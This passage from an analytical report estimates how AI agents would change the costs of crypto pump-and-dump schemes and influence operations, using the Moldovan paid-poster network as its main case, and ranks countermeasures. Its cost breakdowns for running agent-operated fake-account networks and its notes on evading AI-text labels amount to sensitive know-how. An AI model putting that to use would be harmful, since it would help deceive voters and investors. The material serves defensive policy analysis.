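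Pump-and-dump schemes leave evidence in trading data that better writing cannot remove. Even if agents handled all the promotion, real people would still have to buy within seconds, and the detector in *The Doge of Wall Street* would still pick up their rush orders. A slower scheme would be harder to recognize because its trading would look more like the lasting price moves that Moura and colleagues excluded.

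Tracing payments is often the best way to identify the operator. However many personas an agent maintains, someone pays for the accounts, computing and advertisements, and someone collects the profits. Payment records helped the FBI connect Doppelganger's fake news sites, and Gafarov used shared funding to link accounts on pump.fun. Blockchain payments are public, but tying an account to a person usually takes an exchange's customer records or a court order. That can take years. About five years passed between the interview in which Gotbit's founder described his wash-trading code and the US charges.

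## An estimate of what agents would change

The case that agents will transform manipulation campaigns rests on four premises: labour is most of the cost, agents can do the work well enough, the extra output will reach and influence people at the same rate as before, and detection will not increase enough to cancel the gain. These premises hold to very different degrees for pump groups and influence operations.

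### Which premises hold

Labour is most of the cost of an influence operation that employs an office of writers or pays recruits, but only a small part of the cost of a pump group, where a single post reaches every subscriber for free. The organizers' main expenses are the coins they buy in advance and the profit they give up to keep followers interested, so agents would hardly change that budget even if they cost nothing to run.

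Agents can probably write well enough for both. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that the cost of running a model could become negligible next to the wages of the people who write or review posts, and at current prices it is. Managing accounts is harder. IntelEye's agents could post and comment, but only about a tenth of the accounts the company bought worked.

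The premise about reach is the weakest. Sending more messages earns a pump group nothing unless they bring in people with money to lose. Audience size varies so much between influence operations that an average is a poor guide to any one campaign.

Detection probably won't cancel what pump groups gain from using agents, since these groups already advertise in public and prosecutions are slow. For influence operations, it might or might not cancel the gain. A network of agents needs more accounts, which platforms may remove, but it avoids the risk that human recruits will talk to journalists, as they did in a Russian-linked network in Moldova.

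### A network that paid people to post

*Paid to post* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns, describes a network that tried to sway Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election. By August it had recruited about 200 people, though some did no work. Russian-speaking "curators" gave them video lessons by day and held an audio call at 8 every night. Telegram bots assigned tasks and collected links to the finished posts, which determined each person's pay. Reporters from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă exposed the network by joining it.

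The Moldovan network is more useful for this estimate than Project Lakhta because both its pay rates and its audience are known. Project Lakhta's $12 million budget is better documented, but it covered too many activities in too many countries for a cost per post to mean much. DFRLab counted 28,708 posts from 253 accounts in the Moldovan network, mostly on TikTok, with 55.4 million views. Ziarul de Gardă's *Crypto salaries, the comrade and the enemy* reports monthly pay of 600 to 3,000 lei, which is €30 to €150 at the exchange rate VSquare used, or about $35 to $175. A coordinator quoted in Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)* gave 100 posts as an example of a monthly plan. The newspaper's undercover reporter received two payments totaling about $130, according to Radio Moldova.

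The table estimates what the network cost over a year and what agents would cost to produce the same number of posts.

| Item | People | Agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | $30,100 | None | Reported: 100 posts a month. Assumed: midpoint of the reported pay, $105 a month |
| Supervision | $31,500 | $21,000 | Assumed: three curators at $875 a month, or one person at twice that |
| Language models | None | $3,000 | Reported: model prices. Assumed: 100,000 tokens read and 2,000 written per account per day |
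| Images and video | None | $2,900 | Assumed: 10 cents per post; recruits made their own |
| Accounts | Almost none | $5,100 | Assumed: $5 per working account, replaced every three months; recruits used their own phones |
| Distribution | $7,200 | $7,200 | Assumed: 25 cents per post for advertising and bought engagement |
| **Total** | **$68,800** | **$39,200** | |
| **Cost per post** | **$2.40** | **$1.37** | |

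The supervisors' pay comes from the middle of Musser's wage range. The model prices are for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists them as $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written at peak hours, and half that off-peak. Running one account for a day would cost about three cents. The $5 per account is well above the 11 cents the University of Cambridge gives for a TikTok verification, to allow for internet connections and failed registrations.

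Labour makes up 90% of the human budget, so by the first section's formula, free labour would leave only 10% of the cost. Using agents still costs 57% of the original budget because they need a skilled supervisor, as well as accounts, images and video that the recruits supplied as part of a very cheap job.

The saving would be larger if the recruits posted less than their targets required. Between July and September, the network published 12,655 posts, or about 21 a month for each of the 200 recruits. If all 200 had still received $105 a month, each post would have cost about $5 in recruits' pay alone, and agents would do the same work for about a fifth of the total. The actual saving probably lies between this estimate and the one based on targets, because pay depended on output and some recruits were inactive.

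### What the money buys in views

The network's likes are weak evidence of its real audience. Curators told recruits to like, share and comment on one another's posts. The average post had 77 likes, which the network's 253 accounts could have produced themselves.

Views are somewhat better evidence. If every account watched every post once, the network produced 7.3 million of the 55.4 million views. The remaining 48.1 million, about 1,680 per post, count as genuine in this estimate. Some of them may have been bought, since all 55.4 million would have cost only about $6,500 at 2022 prices.

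If the sponsor spent the same $68,800 on agents, one supervisor would still cost $21,000. The rest would buy 75,400 posts, 2.6 times as many as the recruits produced.

| Case | Posts | Cost per post | Cost per 1,000 genuine views |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28,700 | $2.40 | $1.43 |
| Agents, same views per post | 75,400 | $0.91 | $0.54 |
| Agents, views per post fall 29% each time output doubles | 75,400 | $0.91 | $0.88 |
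| Agents, platforms remove accounts twice as often | 58,900 | $1.17 | $0.70 |
| Agents, removals double and views per post halve | 58,900 | $1.17 | $1.39 |

Some evidence suggests that views per post can stay constant as a network grows. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) reported an earlier count of the same network, with 8,514 posts and at least 16 million views. The later count included more than three times as many posts, and both averaged about 1,900 views per post. But the later count also included more than twice as many TikTok accounts and half as many Facebook accounts, and it was made closer to the election. Either difference could have hidden a decline in views per post.

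If the audience could not grow, the extra posts would be wasted and 1,000 genuine views would still cost $1.43. The sponsor would do better to keep output at its old level, which would lower the cost to 81 cents.

Faster removals add little to the cost as long as the replacement accounts reach the same audience. Buying twice as many accounts raises the cost of 1,000 views from 54 to 70 cents. Removals do more damage if they leave new accounts too little time to gain followers. If views per post also halve, agents lose nearly all of their cost advantage over the human network.

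### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the constant-reach case, at 54 cents per 1,000 genuine views, and halves or doubles one assumption at a time. The budget stays at $68,800.

| Assumption | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Views per post | $1.09 | $0.27 |
| Cost of supervision | $0.45 | $0.97 |
| Distribution spending per post | $0.44 | $0.76 |
| Cost of accounts | $0.47 | $0.70 |
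| Model prices | $0.50 | $0.63 |

The number of views per post affects the estimate most, even when every assumption varies by the same factor, and it is by far the most uncertain assumption. The six tweets that OpenAI traced to a single prompt received between 57 and more than 150,000 views. If the agents' posts averaged 100 genuine views, about as many as the most popular Pixiv meme against Sanae Takaichi received, 1,000 views would cost $9, more than six times as much as with human recruits. No plausible change in model prices could offset that.

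Supervision comes second, so the decision to stop checking the agents' work matters more than the choice of model. An unsupervised network would be cheaper, but it might publish embarrassing mistakes or drift from the sponsor's message.

None of these figures measures the cost of changing an opinion. If the views change no votes, lowering their cost does not help a sponsor who wants to win an election.

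### When more pump groups divide the same money

Li and colleagues' PancakeSwap data can be used to estimate roughly how much a late buyer is worth to insiders. Insiders made about $1,300 per pump in 1,496 pumps, and outsiders took part 88,556 times, so insiders earned about $22 each time an outsider joined a pump. Over the study's 16 months, that comes to about $120,000 a month from roughly 5,500 purchases by outsiders.

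One more buyer may be worth much less than the average of $22. In Li and colleagues' regression, doubling a group's membership was associated with only 17% more insider profit. If the number of buyers grows in proportion to membership, each added buyer is worth about $4. That is probably too low, because many members never buy, but $22 is probably too high.

Agents make the biggest difference if recruiting takes conversation. Suppose one in 50 people who chat with a recruiter later buys into a pump. A worker who spends ten minutes on each chat at $5.47 an hour costs about $46 per buyer, more than the campaign would earn even if each buyer were worth $22. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000 per chat costs about $1 per buyer at DeepSeek's peak prices.

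The group must still find people willing to chat. It can afford to spend about 42 cents to start each conversation if a buyer is worth $22, but only 6 cents if a buyer is worth $4. For comparison, each visit to the pharmacy site in the 2008 spam campaign would have cost about $2.60 at retail delivery prices. Agents therefore remove the labour cost that ruled out personal recruiting, but whether it is profitable then depends on how much the group must spend to find people willing to chat.

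Lower costs also attract competitors. Assume that running a group costs $3,000 a month with people and $600 with agents, and that new groups keep appearing until none makes a profit.

| Market | Monthly takings after recruiting costs | Cost per group | Groups it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run the groups | $120,000 | $3,000 | 40 |
| Agents run them, with the same late buyers | $120,000 | $600 | 200 |
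| Agents also bring in 50% more buyers, at $10 each, who are worth $22 each | $153,000 | $600 | 255 |

If the late buyers stay the same, the number of groups grows fivefold, each group's takings fall from $3,000 to $600, and late buyers lose the same amount in total. Their losses grow only when recruiting brings in new money, as in the last row. If the new buyers were worth $4 each, nobody would pay $10 to recruit them, and the market would stay at 200 groups.

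The number of groups might also affect the size of the pool of money. Most people who lose money in a pump skip the same channel's next one, so more frequent pumps could use up newcomers faster. But small groups earn almost as much per pump as large ones in Li and colleagues' data. Several small groups might therefore take more from a crowd than one large group, at least if people belonged to more than one of them. Agents that trade for their owners could also enlarge the pool without any recruiting.

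### Who would enter

Anthropic argues that AI reduces the skill and labour each cyberattack takes but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. The same argument seems to apply to manipulation campaigns. In one of Anthropic's cyberattack cases, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. Another attacker used one method against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

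The comparison holds for costs but much less well for payoffs. A hacker who breaks into a company's network does not need anyone's attention, and stealing one company's data leaves other companies' data still there to steal. A propagandist needs readers, who can ignore the message, and a pump group competes with other groups for the same buyers. Lower costs should therefore increase the number of campaigns more than their total effect.

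The argument applies best to firms that sell influence to clients, because they are paid whether or not their campaigns change anyone's mind. The French agency that Anthropic exposed published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, many of them on mineral deals or tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic saw signs that one or more customers had an interest in that conflict but could not confirm who they were. The Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. One operator in Anthropic's cases was preparing a course on the method.

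Campaigns on local issues also become affordable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably working for a private Chinese technology company, who requested comic strips about a US power grid operator's capacity auctions, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. Few propaganda offices would have paid a writer to spend a day on such an obscure subject. The campaign does not appear to have spread beyond its own accounts. The operators seem to have recognized this problem, since one of their reports proposed combining ordinary posts with Facebook advertisements.

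The smallest entrants may work for a cause rather than a fee. If a volunteer supervised the agents for free, a network a tenth the size of the Moldovan one would cost about $1,800 a year. A hobbyist could afford that, but most would not know how to get the 4.8 million genuine views that the Moldovan average implies. The volunteer would not need to speak the audience's language well, which matters most for languages with few speakers to hire. A small country also takes fewer views to cover. Moldova has roughly 2.4 million people, so the Moldovan network's 48 million views amount to about 20 per inhabitant.

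### Better agents and limited attention

People who expect a large change can argue that past campaigns failed because their operators were bad at the job. This argument has some merit. The Kosovo group reached millions of Americans in 2020 with a handful of accounts, so a talent for making shareable posts can replace both staff and money. If agents acquired that talent, the results of earlier AI campaigns would be a poor guide to future ones. Many of those campaigns drew far fewer views per post than the Moldovan recruits did, so there is clearly room for improvement.

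Legitimate publishers, candidates and advertisers will have the same agents as covert campaigns. They compete with those campaigns for places in people's feeds, usually start with more followers, and do not have their accounts repeatedly deleted by platforms. A covert campaign gains from better agents only to the extent that it uses them sooner or more ruthlessly than everyone else.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* gives a different reason for concern about China's "cyber special operations". It argues that the permanent organization behind them is what matters, not their limited engagement. Such an organization is dangerous to dissidents it chooses to harass, and a government could use it in a crisis. But the argument is weak for mass persuasion, because by its own count the unit drew little response even with all its staff and accounts.

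People have only so many hours to read, however skilled the agents become, but this limits all campaigns together far more than any one of them. A single campaign could grow a great deal before reaching that limit. Deceptive networks accounted for only a tiny share of the political content people viewed on Facebook before the 2020 US election. Even if the Moldovan network had grown tenfold at constant reach, it would have needed only about 200 views per inhabitant a year, or roughly one every two days.

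A campaign using agents would probably run out of persuadable people before it ran out of viewers. The Russian tweets of 2016 went mostly to a small group of people who probably agreed with them already. The tenth video shown to a supporter counts as a view but is unlikely to change a vote. For a campaign like the Moldovan one, the most reasonable estimate is that genuine views would become 40% cheaper if views per post fell and up to 60% cheaper if they stayed constant. The saving per changed opinion would probably be smaller.

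## Which countermeasures keep working as campaigns grow

A defence that works against a hundred fake accounts may fail against a hundred thousand. A countermeasure scales if it imposes an extra cost on the campaign for every account, message or dollar added, while the defender's costs rise more slowly. This comparison has to account for how operators respond, since many measures work only until someone finds a cheap substitute, and for the burden on honest users, who greatly outnumber fake ones.

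### Reading posts and labelling AI text

Reviewing posts one by one does not keep working as campaigns grow. In Musser's example, a person can read a draft for about 6 cents, and a model can write one for 1 cent. A platform whose reviewers work at the same speed and wage also pays about 6 cents per post, but its reviewers have to read the honest posts too. If one post in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, the platform spends about $60 for each one it finds.

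A language model could review posts far more cheaply than people can. At DeepSeek's peak price, processing 1,000 posts of 100 tokens each costs 3 cents. But a campaign's posts can be true and reasonable, and a single post doesn't show whether its writer runs 200 other accounts. Post-by-post review is still useful against material that breaks the rules no matter who wrote it, such as a threat.

Labels for AI-written text have a similar weakness, because an operator can avoid them at almost no cost per message. AI companies can build a hidden statistical pattern into what their models write, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated text in a form that software can read. But an operator can use an open-weight model that adds no mark, or have such a model rewrite marked text. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists detection of AI content among the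 defences that often fail against highly capable AI.

The labels would also flag someone who uses AI to translate an honest opinion but miss the research that Dark Clark's human employees wrote. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts by how likely they are to come from a swarm. That is closer to what readers need to know, but they warn that swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled.

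### Removing whole networks

Removing a whole network is more efficient than removing accounts one at a time, because one piece of evidence can expose thousands of accounts. In the largest recent example, X announced on August 27, 2026, that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate over AI and energy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes posts claiming that data centers raise household electricity bills and strain the grid, some with cartoons of data center operators getting rich.

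X said it had suspended the accounts that broke its authenticity policy. It did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people saw the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. At the average price of a phone verification for X, replacing all 200,000 would cost about $20,000, which a government could easily afford. The loss would be much greater if the accounts had built up real followings, but X gave no follower figures.

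Earlier removals of similar size did not end such operations. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, reports that Twitter suspended a network of about 200,000 accounts in 2019, during the Hong Kong protests, and disclosed another of more than 170,000 in 2020. The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. It also quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who said in January 2026 that the government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts registered before he restricted sign-ups. If he was right, 200,000 accounts would be 2% to 4% of the pool.

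An experiment on Twitter in the early 2010s suggests that the effect of removing fake accounts can fade within weeks. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, then trained software to recognize the sellers' registration patterns. The software found millions more fake accounts. Immediately after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of the new accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 50%, and the sellers had not changed their prices.

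Removal therefore keeps working as campaigns grow only if the platform does it repeatedly. Most of the platform's cost is in building the detector, and checking another account adds little. Agents could make detection harder by registering each account differently. But frequent removals leave accounts less time to gain followers, and in the Moldovan estimate this eliminated nearly all of the agents' cost advantage.

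### The dispute over outside research

Outside researchers used to supply the kind of figures missing from X's announcement. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) argues that the United States has dismantled much of its capacity to do this work. DiResta was at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform removals between 2019 and 2024. The platforms decided what to remove and often gave researchers the data afterwards. A platform can see devices and login records only on its own service, while outsiders can follow a campaign across several services and check the platform's claims about who was behind it.

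They can also find out whether anyone paid attention. Just before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter released data on six networks, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. Without such data, the public may hear only that a foreign government had a very large number of fake accounts.

Critics fear that this kind of research lets a government suppress speech without openly ordering it. In 2020, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that DiResta helped run and that could alert platforms. Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, calls the arrangement "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta replies that the center sent only 15 relevant tips, none of them a request to censor anyone, and that the researchers thought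 nine were worth a platform's attention. The platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. DiResta is defending her own project, but her figures make it hard to describe this channel as a large censorship program.

They don't remove the wider concern that a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an official tip as an instruction, however politely officials word it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether those contacts had been lawful.

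This concern applies mainly to government tips before a removal. Releasing data afterwards removes nobody's posts and lets critics look for people the platform wrongly accused, provided the release protects those people's privacy. Rogers herself welcomed X's announcement as a move toward exposing propaganda. Publication also scales well because one dataset can serve any number of researchers. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage this kind of data access, and perhaps to require audits of how platforms detect manipulation. They also warn that politicians could use badly designed mandates to punish particular platforms.

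### Making accounts dearer

A charge on every new account looks like an ideal measure, since a campaign with 1,000 accounts pays 1,000 times as much as an ordinary user. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show why campaigns often pay much less than that. If a phone number costs *K*, can verify *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, then:

**Cost per account = K/m + c**

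A platform that assumes one number per account expects each account to cost *K* + *c*. Maleki and colleagues applied the formula to prices other researchers had published for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A single verification code cost 14 cents, and solving a visual puzzle and obtaining an email address added about half a cent, so an account cost an honest user 14.6 cents. A bulk buyer could get a SIM card for 14 to 42 cents and use it for at least five accounts, which cut the cost to between 3.4 and 9 cents each. Estimates based on one number per account were 1.6 to 4.3 times the bulk buyer's actual cost.

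The details of a countermeasure determine who pays for it. Maleki and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect a buyer of 60 accounts who pays the higher SIM price and whose total bill is $5.38 before any change.

| Change | Added cost for 60 fake accounts | Added cost for one honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Single codes cost 1 cent more | None | 1 cent |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | 12 cents | None |
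| No more than three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

Limiting the number of accounts per phone number is the best of the three countermeasures, because it raises the buyer's bill by 62% without burdening people who have one account. It would somewhat burden families and small businesses that share a number. The prices are old, and five accounts per card is the lowest figure the evidence supports, so the exact amounts matter less than the comparison.

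A limit set by one platform also doesn't stop vendors from spreading the cost of a SIM card across many platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, a single card can serve hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost from popular apps before selling verifications for the rest. Laws on SIM cards affect all these platforms at once. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of cards that vendors use. A Russian law against registering accounts for other people had led vendors to suspend verifications for Russian numbers by September 2025. But vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries, which a campaign on Facebook can use just as well.

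These measures keep working as campaigns grow, but they start from very low prices. Even a fourfold increase in the price of an X verification would bring it to only 40 cents. Identity checks for SIM cards can raise prices much further, as in Japan, but they create a record that an authoritarian government could use to find its critics.

### One account per person

Personhood credentials are meant to ensure that each additional account requires an additional person. In the design Adler and colleagues describe, an issuer such as a government confirms that someone is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The person's device can then use cryptography to prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof creates a different pseudonym on each website. A website can recognize someone who tries to register twice or return after a ban, but neither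 the website nor the issuer can connect that person's activity on different websites.

Limiting each person to one credential per issuer would hinder a network of agents more than higher phone costs would, because an agent cannot appear in person or forge the cryptography. But if a platform accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts. The credential also doesn't prevent its holder from handing an account to an agent after signing up.

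Even with perfect verification technology, people could still rent out their identities. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, required its members to prove periodically that each was a unique person. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that "puppeteers" soon controlled many of the accounts, and that at best they paid the real people behind them to keep passing the test. The paper reports that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Idena paid rewards to verified members, which gave puppeteers an unusually strong motive. On an ordinary social network, the campaign's sponsor would have to provide the money. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of what fake identities cost, similarly concludes that such systems work only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials.

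A rented identity may be cheap. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* cites a Chinese news outlet's report that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. The scans were meant for World ID, a credential from a company associated with OpenAI's Sam Altman. It was unclear whether they were genuine or worked. The company denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had found several hundred cases of fraud involving its credentials.

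Renting a credential for each account would change the economics of agents, even at $30 per credential. The agents in the Moldovan estimate used about 1,000 accounts a year, at $5 each. If a $30 credential replaced that $5 cost, spending on accounts would rise from $5,100 to about $30,400, and the total for agents would rise from $39,200 to about $64,500. That is almost as much as the $68,800 for human recruits, who could use their own credentials. This assumes that the platform demands a credential from everyone and that thousands of new customers do not push up the price of renting one.

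No large platform could easily require an iris scan yet. By April 2026, only 18 million people had scanned their irises for World ID (Biometric Update, *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*). The system also lets people verify themselves with a government document or just a selfie, and each company chooses which level to require (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). AI can already imitate faces on video, so a selfie is weak proof that somebody is real.

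The burden on honest users could be heavy. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and readers might dismiss anyone who posts without one. People might be afraid to speak if they don't trust the promise of anonymity. Making the credential optional would reduce these harms, but it would let campaigns continue among unverified accounts.

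### Limiting what new accounts can do

Waiting periods for new accounts and removals of fake ones reinforce each other. A platform can let anyone join but restrict how far new accounts' posts travel. Suppose posts get little distribution during an account's first 30 days. A fake account that survives for 90 days then has 60 useful days, so each useful day costs 1.5 times as much as it would without the waiting period. If the platform removes fakes faster and the account survives only 35 days, just five are useful, and each costs seven times as much as it would without the waiting period.

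A 30-day restriction on new accounts works only if the platform can recognize fake accounts before it ends. An operator can have them post harmless material until then. At the model prices in the previous section, running an agent for those 30 days costs about 90 cents. The restriction would not affect Bier's pool of old accounts.

Approval from established users is harder to fake than account age. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no reputation system can resist fake accounts if it treats all accounts alike, because the fakes can vouch for one another. Some systems instead start from accounts known to be genuine and pass trust along the links between users. Fakes receive little trust as long as few real people connect with them. An agent that is good at making friends could get more real people to connect with its fakes,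 but winning them over one at a time is much slower than registering accounts.

All of these restrictions harm honest newcomers. A whistleblower may need to reach many people on the first day, and a new user with something worth saying may give up after a month without an audience.

Platforms can also withhold money. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that they pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms and ignore fake engagement when ranking posts or sharing advertising revenue. This would be cheap to apply once a platform had identified the fakes, and it would remove the motive for networks that exist to earn money. Platforms may be reluctant, because fake engagement can also inflate the audience figures that attract advertisers. A state running an influence operation would lose some reach, but it doesn't need the revenue.

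### What monitoring by AI companies can still do

An AI company can screen requests automatically, so its costs need not grow much with the number of propagandists. But, as Musser's estimate showed, it can't raise a campaign's costs much before propagandists switch to open-weight models.

Monitoring is more valuable for what it reveals, because a user's requests can contain plans and status reports that no platform ever sees. X announced that it had found accounts attacking American data centers two months after OpenAI described the Chinese-linked campaign on the same theme. Neither company has shown publicly that the two were connected, but a report like OpenAI's gives other companies slogans and images to search for. Users lose some privacy, since investigators may read conversations that turn out to be innocent.

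### The precedent from email spam

Spammers found new computers and web addresses faster than defenders could block them, so researchers looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything a spammer needs to turn an email into a sale. The researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months and identified the companies that registered and hosted the sites. They also placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica goods and software, and for 76 of them learned which bank had taken the payment.

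Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam that Levchenko and colleagues studied. One Russian company registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but spammers could choose from about 900 such companies, and a new address could cost less than a dollar. Getting a new merchant account took at least five days, and often weeks, and providers could keep some of the seller's money if problems arose. A defender could identify the bank with a single test purchase. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few banks that served spammers.

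Spammers' business partners also could absorb only small losses. Savage (2013), a co-author of the study, put profit at 16.3% of revenue in a breakdown of the business.

Companies whose products the sites had copied soon tried a version of this approach. From November 2011, they made test purchases, identified the sellers' merchant accounts and complained to the card network. In nearly every case, the account disappeared within 30 days. But many sellers survived by moving to another bank. Researchers kept placing orders after accounts had gone out of use.

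| What happened to the next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 46% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but put few of them out of business. The exception was pirated software, where later orders failed for 6 of the 16 accounts that had drawn complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 others. The numbers are small, but sellers' messages support them. One program told its partners it was closing until it could find a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all such programs had closed. A major software company had pursued every seller and then every new account they opened. The campaign against online pharmacies was less thorough, and pharmacies earned more, so they could afford to keep looking for banks.

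Some sellers tried to screen out investigators by demanding photo identification. This also drove away real customers, and one seller's partner complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Customers may also refuse to follow a seller to a less familiar payment method. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal, few customers who had paid by regulated methods switched to Bitcoin.

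The comparison fails for state-funded influence operations because their readers buy nothing. The sponsor can pay a contractor at home, where foreign banks can't block the payment, and purchases abroad, such as Doppelganger's web addresses, are small and easy to replace. Sanctions did not stop the Social Design Agency from advertising on Meta's platforms. The Moldovan network was more exposed because it had to pay about 200 people in another country. Replacing those people with agents would eliminate the payments and the records they leave.

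Pump groups need other people's money, but their members already hold cryptocurrency, so blocking card payments would mostly affect newcomers. The nearest equivalent to the spammers' banks is the exchange where organizers sell their coins or turn the proceeds into ordinary money.

### Stopping pumps or recovering the money

An exchange can limit what a pump earns without recognizing it as a pump. US stock exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. A cryptocurrency exchange could similarly pause trading in any coin that rose 10% within a minute. Organizers who had planned to sell after the average rise of about 25% could make at most 10% before the pause. The pause would also give members time to think, when the scheme depends on people buying within seconds. Applying the rule to another pump costs the exchange almost nothing,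 and honest traders would lose only a few minutes when real news moved a price.

The exchange has little incentive to adopt such a rule because it earns fees from every trade in a pump. Organizers could also raise the price more slowly or move to a decentralized exchange, where no company can stop the trading. Moving might reduce their income, since insiders made far less per pump on PancakeSwap than on centralized exchanges, though the figures come from different years.

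Stricter listing rules would have a similar effect. If exchanges stopped listing coins that hardly anyone trades, pump groups would lose their favourite targets there, but honest holders would find those coins harder to sell. Listing rules can't make targets scarce on pump.fun, where new coins appear constantly.

Telegram could act earlier by closing the channels. Organizers can open a new channel for free, but they would have to rebuild their audience after each closure. Software can check messages for announcements in microseconds, which keeps Telegram's costs low, but it makes enough mistakes that a person should review a channel before Telegram closes it. Organizers would probably respond by keeping spare channels and moving members into private groups. Closures would do the most damage if Telegram concentrated on channels that direct other channels, such as those Perseus is designed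 to identify.

Tracing can connect many pumps to one organizer, so its cost per pump falls as a group becomes more active. Exchanges that check their customers' identities can also freeze the money. Organizers can avoid those exchanges, but then their earnings are harder to spend. In September 2024, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, announced that if authorities made a valid legal request, the company would give them the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who break its rules. This gives investigators another way to identify the person behind an alias.

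The law on crypto manipulation is clearer in the EU than in the United States. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has banned manipulation since December 30, 2024. The ban covers trades that push a price to an artificial level, so regulators do not always have to prove that organizers lied. It also covers people who promote a coin without disclosing that they hold it. Firms that arrange or carry out trades must watch for manipulation and report it. These rules apply to coins that are admitted to trading on a regulated platform or awaiting admission, so many coins that trade only on decentralized exchanges probably fall outside them.

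In the United States, the laws that apply to manipulating a coin depend partly on what kind of asset it is. The main statute against market manipulation covers securities, and SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical meme coins are not securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission can bring civil cases over coins that count as commodities, as it did in 2021 against the software entrepreneur John McAfee over an alleged pump-and-dump. The criminal wire fraud law covers any asset, but prosecutors have to prove a scheme to obtain money by deception. That is easier to prove against a firm like Gotbit, which faked trading volume, than against a group that announces its pump to everyone taking part.

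Prosecution works less well as small groups multiply, because each case takes years of work. In the previous section's example, agents increased the number of pump groups from 40 to 200. If prosecutors could bring ten cases a year, a group's annual chance of facing one would fall from 25% to 5%. Prosecutors can do more by pursuing firms that serve many clients, as they did with Gotbit.

### How the measures rank

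This ranking reflects how well each measure scales, how easily a campaign can avoid it and how much it burdens honest users. It is a judgement, because few of these measures have been used against campaigns run by agents. "Profit-seeking networks" means those that earn money from their audience. Firms that sell influence to clients are closer to the last column, since platforms do not pay them. The table omits outside research because it mainly helps direct other measures at the right targets.

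| Rank | Pump-and-dump groups | Profit-seeking influence networks | State-funded influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price limits and trading pauses | Withholding platform payments | Repeated removal of networks, with limits on new accounts |
| 2 | Tracing and freezing proceeds | Repeated removal of networks, with limits on new accounts | Limits on accounts per phone number and bans on SIM farms |
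| 3 | Closing the channels that direct pumps | Limits on accounts per phone number and bans on SIM farms | Personhood credentials |
| 4 | Prosecuting firms that serve many clients | Personhood credentials | Monitoring by AI companies |
| 5 | Stricter listing rules | Monitoring by AI companies | Prosecution and sanctions |
| 6 | Monitoring by AI companies | Prosecution | Reviewing posts one by one |
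| 7 | Labelling AI text | Labelling AI text | Labelling AI text |
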